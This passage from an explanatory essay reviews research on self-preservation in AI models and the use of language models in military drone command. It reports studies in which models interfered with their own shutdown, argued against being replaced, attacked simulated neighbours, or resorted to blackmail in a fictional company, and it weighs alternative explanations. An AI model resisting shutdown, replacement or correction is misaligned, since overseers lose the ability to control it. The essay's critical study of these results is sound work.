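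Mistakes by autonomous guns and AI advisers could still compound each other. If a gun wrongly fired on a launch and killed its crew, both governments might ask an AI model for options, and aggressive advice could lead to a series of deliberate attacks. The distinction between weapon and adviser would also begin to disappear if a military let a general model direct weapons, and the wording of an order could then affect which targets a weapon attacks. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to become more involved in choosing targets and assessing escalation.

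### What a decisive game would have to vary

A game about the defence of uncrewed systems would need two human teams. One would own an armed patrol boat, and the other would own a craft that approaches it. After the boat fires, each team would decide what to do next without knowing the other's plans. The organisers would run the same incident in several versions:

| What changes | Versions | Question it would answer |
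|---|---|---|
| The patrol boat | Crewed or uncrewed | Does the lack of a crew still calm the owner after the boat has killed someone? |
| The decision to fire | An operator or software | Does the other side react differently to an automatic shot? |
| The approaching craft | Crewed or uncrewed | Do deaths drive the response, or does the attack itself? |
| The time before the next automatic shot | Two seconds or ten minutes | Does speed cause escalation when everything else stays the same? |

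Testing every combination would require 16 versions of the game. With five pairs of four-person teams for each version, the organisers would need 640 players, compared with Lin-Greenberg's 28. They could first run the versions with language models to help find unclear instructions, but the models' answers could not replace people's until researchers had compared the two on the same crisis.

The owner should also be able to claim that a software fault caused the shot. A government would have every reason to claim this even if it were untrue, and the other team would have to decide whether to believe it. The organisers could vary the evidence, for example by letting the owner hand over the weapon's log.

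A much smaller game could begin with two versions. In one, four sailors tow away an uncrewed boat, which does not fire. In the other, the boat's gun fires automatically and kills all four. The players would act as the sailors' government and have 30 minutes to draft a response.

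## Laboratory tests of self-preservation in AI models

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated test in which a drone attacked its operator, according to PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*. The drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human making the final decision. Hamilton said training had taught the software to prefer destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator when the answer was no. He said that after further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the operator's communication tower.

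No such test took place. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had held the conference, added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, as Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said in a statement quoted in Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*. He added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

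The story still circulates, partly because the original version was easy to share. According to Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone*, the society's write-up had the heading "Is Skynet here already?", after the murderous AI in the Terminator films. People shared screenshots of it, which could not be updated with the later correction. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* now includes the correction, but its web address still contains the false claim. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* reports that Hamilton continued to defend the example as an illustration of real challenges.

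In the thought experiment, the drone attacks its operator to protect its score. Nobody threatens the drone, so even as a hypothetical the story is not really about self-preservation. It also works only if the designers let silence count as permission. If the drone needed a "yes" before each strike, killing the operator would leave it unable to score at all. The same design mistake would leave a patrol boat without an off switch when its communications are jammed.

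### Survival against a task

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had eight language models control simulated creatures on a 30-by-30 grid. A creature uses energy with every step, regains it by finding food, and dies when its energy runs out. In some versions of the experiment, it can also give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy.

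In one test, the model had to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in some runs and crossed poison in others, where the instructions warned that a creature that stepped on it would soon die.

| Model | Obeyed on the safe route | Obeyed when the route was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
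| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

The rates are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six runs for each. GPT-4o would then have obeyed in all six runs on the safe route and two of six on the poisoned one. If the poison made no difference, the chance of all four refusals falling in the poisoned runs would be about 3 per cent. Two other models showed the same drop, so the effect is probably real. Masumori and Ikegami also count GPT-4o-mini as putting survival first, but it obeyed only half the time when there was no threat.

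A model could refuse to cross the poison without valuing its own survival, because it might reasonably conclude that a dead creature couldn't fetch the treasure. The three models that always obeyed got about seven squares north on the poisoned route, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one, perhaps because the poison killed them. The instructions also didn't specify whether to pursue the treasure even if that meant dying.

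In another test, two creatures stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Standing still used one unit per step, so a creature that killed the other could survive about 20 steps longer. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of runs and the two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of runs.

The researchers then added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the instructions. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. A survival instinct should not depend so much on one sentence, but Masumori and Ikegami think the drop suggests that GPT-4o had a genuine one and was not just playing a game. The original instructions mentioned death and killing and asked the model for its "thoughts and feelings", which encourages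 it to write like a creature in danger. Milder words than "kill" produced similar results, so that word alone does not explain the attacks.

### Arguing against a replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 invented decisions about software upgrades. For each decision, the model sees test scores for a system in use and a possible replacement, which scores up to five percentage points higher on average. The model decides twice from the same scores, once in the role of the existing system and once in the role of the replacement. If it chooses to keep the existing system in the first role but to replace it in the second, the researchers count this as self-preservation.

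The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40 per cent. Newer models did not always have lower rates. GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20.3 per cent, while GPT-5.2 had 61.3 per cent. Models in the role of the existing system often warned of switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when in the role of the replacement. In a further test on six models, the rates ranged from 31 to 78 per cent even though the existing system was known to write malicious or insecure code.

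To measure how much the wording mattered, the researchers added a sentence to the instructions for two versions of Qwen3-30B, a Chinese model. One version answers immediately, and the other reasons at length first.

| Added instruction | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The researchers will compare its answer with a competitor's | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
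| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's utility above your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Without an added sentence, the reasoning version's rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so some of its smaller changes may be due to chance. A direct instruction to accept replacement had a large effect on both versions, but the faster one still favoured keeping its role in almost a third of cases.

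The models may have been arguing for whichever side they were given. Migliarini and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking each model to judge the same numbers as an outsider. They report that a model's judgment as an outsider usually matched its judgment as the replacement, which suggests that it was biased when it played the existing system. Across the models, this bias was strongest when the scores were close. But in those cases gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, mostly agreed as an outsider with the judgment it gave as the existing system. It was apparently overstating the case for the replacement when it played that role, which is better explained by arguing for an assigned side than by self-preservation.

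A low rate of self-preservation isn't necessarily good either, because a weapon that stood down for anyone who asked would be easy to disarm. In a comparison based on real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing itself, agreed to be replaced by nearly any model, including ones with lower reported scores.

### Shutdown, and a robot dog

Other researchers have tested whether models let people switch them off. Schlatter et al. found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) that some models interfered with their shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The rate varied greatly with the model and the wording. Thorstad points out that most of the results for the other 12 models in this study could count as evidence against a widespread tendency to resist shutdown.

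Palisade Research has repeated the experiment with a physical robot. Its *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model steering a robot dog on patrol acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common, but did not end it in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show whether the real robot behaves differently from the simulated one, because three cases in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent. The experiment did not involve a weapon, so it cannot show whether a model would use force to keep running.

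Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of self-preservation and related behaviour in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rate the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards self-preservation but has serious weaknesses, not that self-preservation is unlikely. None of the 19 studies was realistic enough for its results to apply reliably to real use. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results. They covered only systems available up to mid-2025, so their rating is of little use for judging the newest models.

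### What might explain the results

A model may resist shutdown because it is trying to finish its task. At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) investigated an earlier version of the Schlatter experiment in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in Gemini and in two OpenAI models. The models also complied perfectly when asked to shut down only after finishing their work. They conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they do not rule out such a drive.

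Given the 97 per cent rate that Schlatter et al. found, unclear instructions cannot fully explain every model's behaviour, but a strong drive to finish the task still could. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tested shutdown requests during more realistic work. Models' stated reasons for not complying included the priority of the task and doubts about whether the request had proper authority.

The test itself may also cause the behaviour. Gemini often treated the situation as a puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare it to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking a key will end the game may assume the warning is part of the game. *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a study of how models behave under threat, asked models for "superficial thoughts" to show users and "true inner thoughts" that nobody would know. A model that describes a secret wish to survive may only be completing the story these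 instructions set up.

The models may also be imitating the human writing they learned from, which is full of characters who plead for their lives. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while tighter constraints reduced it in most. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on example answers that argued against shutdown by listing what would be lost, such as unfinished work. The models then made similar arguments in new conversations. This shows that example texts can produce such behaviour, but not that they produced it in the other experiments.

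The best evidence for something closer to real self-preservation comes from a 2025 Anthropic experiment, which a reader quotes in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post. The models acted as assistants in a fictional company that planned to replace them. Most resorted to blackmail even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement shared their aims, which is hard to explain by a drive to finish a particular task. But some models distrusted the description of their replacement, and others reasoned that their removal would hurt the company. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

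Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one feature of an experiment at a time:

| Explanation | What should make the resistance disappear |
|---|---|
| A drive to finish the task | The task is complete, or another system will certainly complete it |
| Ambiguous instructions | A clear statement of whether the task or the shutdown comes first |
| Imitation of stories | Neutral wording, or training texts without stories of machines that fight to survive |
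| A test artefact | A realistic setting that the model does not take for a puzzle |
| Real self-preservation | None of these changes alone; the model would also give up other things to keep running |

No published study described here makes all these changes to the same model. The last row is the hardest to establish, because researchers can always suspect a cause they have not yet removed. It would help to measure how much task performance a model will give up to keep running. If it accepts a worse result on every task it has just to keep running afterwards, the drive to finish those tasks cannot explain its choice.

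Why a model resists shutdown matters less to someone in the line of fire than to the engineer who has to fix the weapon. One reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that a model that works out afresh for each task why it should avoid shutdown is about as dangerous as one with a permanent wish to survive. The reply was that people can control a goal that comes from instructions by adding limits that override it. On an armed boat, such a limit might be an order to accept the loss of the hull rather than fire on people. The disagreement therefore depends on how reliably models follow such limits in untested situations. Qwen3 favoured its role in 32 per cent of cases despite an instruction to accept replacement, which is not encouraging, although its reasoning version did much better.

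### How targeting software differs

Researchers could not run these experiments on most of the software that now steers drones to their targets, because a drone's target lock, like a Phalanx gun, cannot process a message about its own replacement.

| | Language model acting as an agent | Typical targeting software |
|---|---|---|
| What it receives | Instructions, messages, often pictures, and a record of earlier steps | Camera images or radar echoes |
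| What it produces | Plans and commands for other programs | An object's class or position, or a steering correction |
| Its goal | Set by instructions and training, and may last for hours or longer | To recognise or follow the current target |
| What it can represent about shutdown | That somebody intends to switch it off, and why | Nothing |

A high rate of self-preservation in a chatbot is therefore not evidence that a drone's camera software will protect the drone. The software could still make the drone dangerous by mistaking an ambulance for a tank, but that would be a recognition error. These language-model experiments also do not test for the early firing that the patrol boat might learn in simulation, which it could learn without understanding shutdown.

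A weapon can also combine both kinds of software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on the different kinds of military AI, notes that a system that isn't itself a language model may use one for a particular function. For example, a drone swarm could use image recognition to find vehicles and a language model to decide which drone goes where.

### Language models in command of drones

The US military is paying companies to develop something close to this. In January 2026 it launched a competition worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one person direct many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group helped to launch the competition, as saying that commanders should be able to direct the machines "through plain language". The Pentagon announced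 progress on 19 November but has not yet published the results. In Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), Max Strasiser, who helps to lead Project Agincourt, says that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations".

In the Pentagon's drone swarm competition, OpenAI's open model would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or choose targets, according to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that SpaceX and xAI are working together on the entire project. It also says that later phases of the competition include finding and engaging targets, and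 that several defence officials want to limit generative AI to translating commands.

That limit would leave the model some influence over the use of force. If a commander says "protect the boats", software has to turn this into instructions about how close another craft may come and what the drones should do if it comes closer. Leaving out "but don't fire on people" could have serious consequences, even if the model never selected a target.

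In a California demonstration by Scout AI, an American start-up, a person entered a command and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) planned the mission, according to TechSpot's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer*. The model delegated the work to smaller models on a ground vehicle and drones, which found a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone. Scout AI says that the commander approves the plan before the system carries it out, and that the system then adjusts the plan as the situation changes. Approval protects against a bad plan only if those adjustments cannot add a new target. The company has an $11 million Pentagon contract for a command system called Ox, according to *An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots*.

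These are prototypes and company claims, and no public account describes a language model with authority to fire a weapon in regular military service. But the demonstration shows that the obstacles to this are no longer mainly technical. Researchers have also simulated defensive uses. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a language model repeatedly assigns interceptors to attackers to protect a set of assets, while conventional guidance software flies the interceptors.

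A model in this position would have much of what the self-preservation argument requires, including a lasting mission, information about threats and influence over weapons. It might also decide when to involve a person. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that even when programmers write explicit rules about when to ask a human, a language model may have to interpret them.

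Before giving such a system weapons, engineers could test whether it favours itself. They could simulate the same attack on two identical vehicles twice, telling the model the first time that it is running on one vehicle and the second time that it is running on the other. A backup elsewhere would be ready to take over at once, so losing either vehicle would do the same harm to the mission. If the model sent more interceptors to whichever vehicle it was told it was on, the need to finish the mission could not explain the difference, though the model might still be imitating stories about machines that protect themselves.

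The surrounding software determines whether such a preference could lead to shooting. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that a model's output becomes an action only when another program carries it out. If that program fires a weapon only when a person signals it to, the model might still send its interceptors to the wrong vehicle, but it could not open fire by itself.
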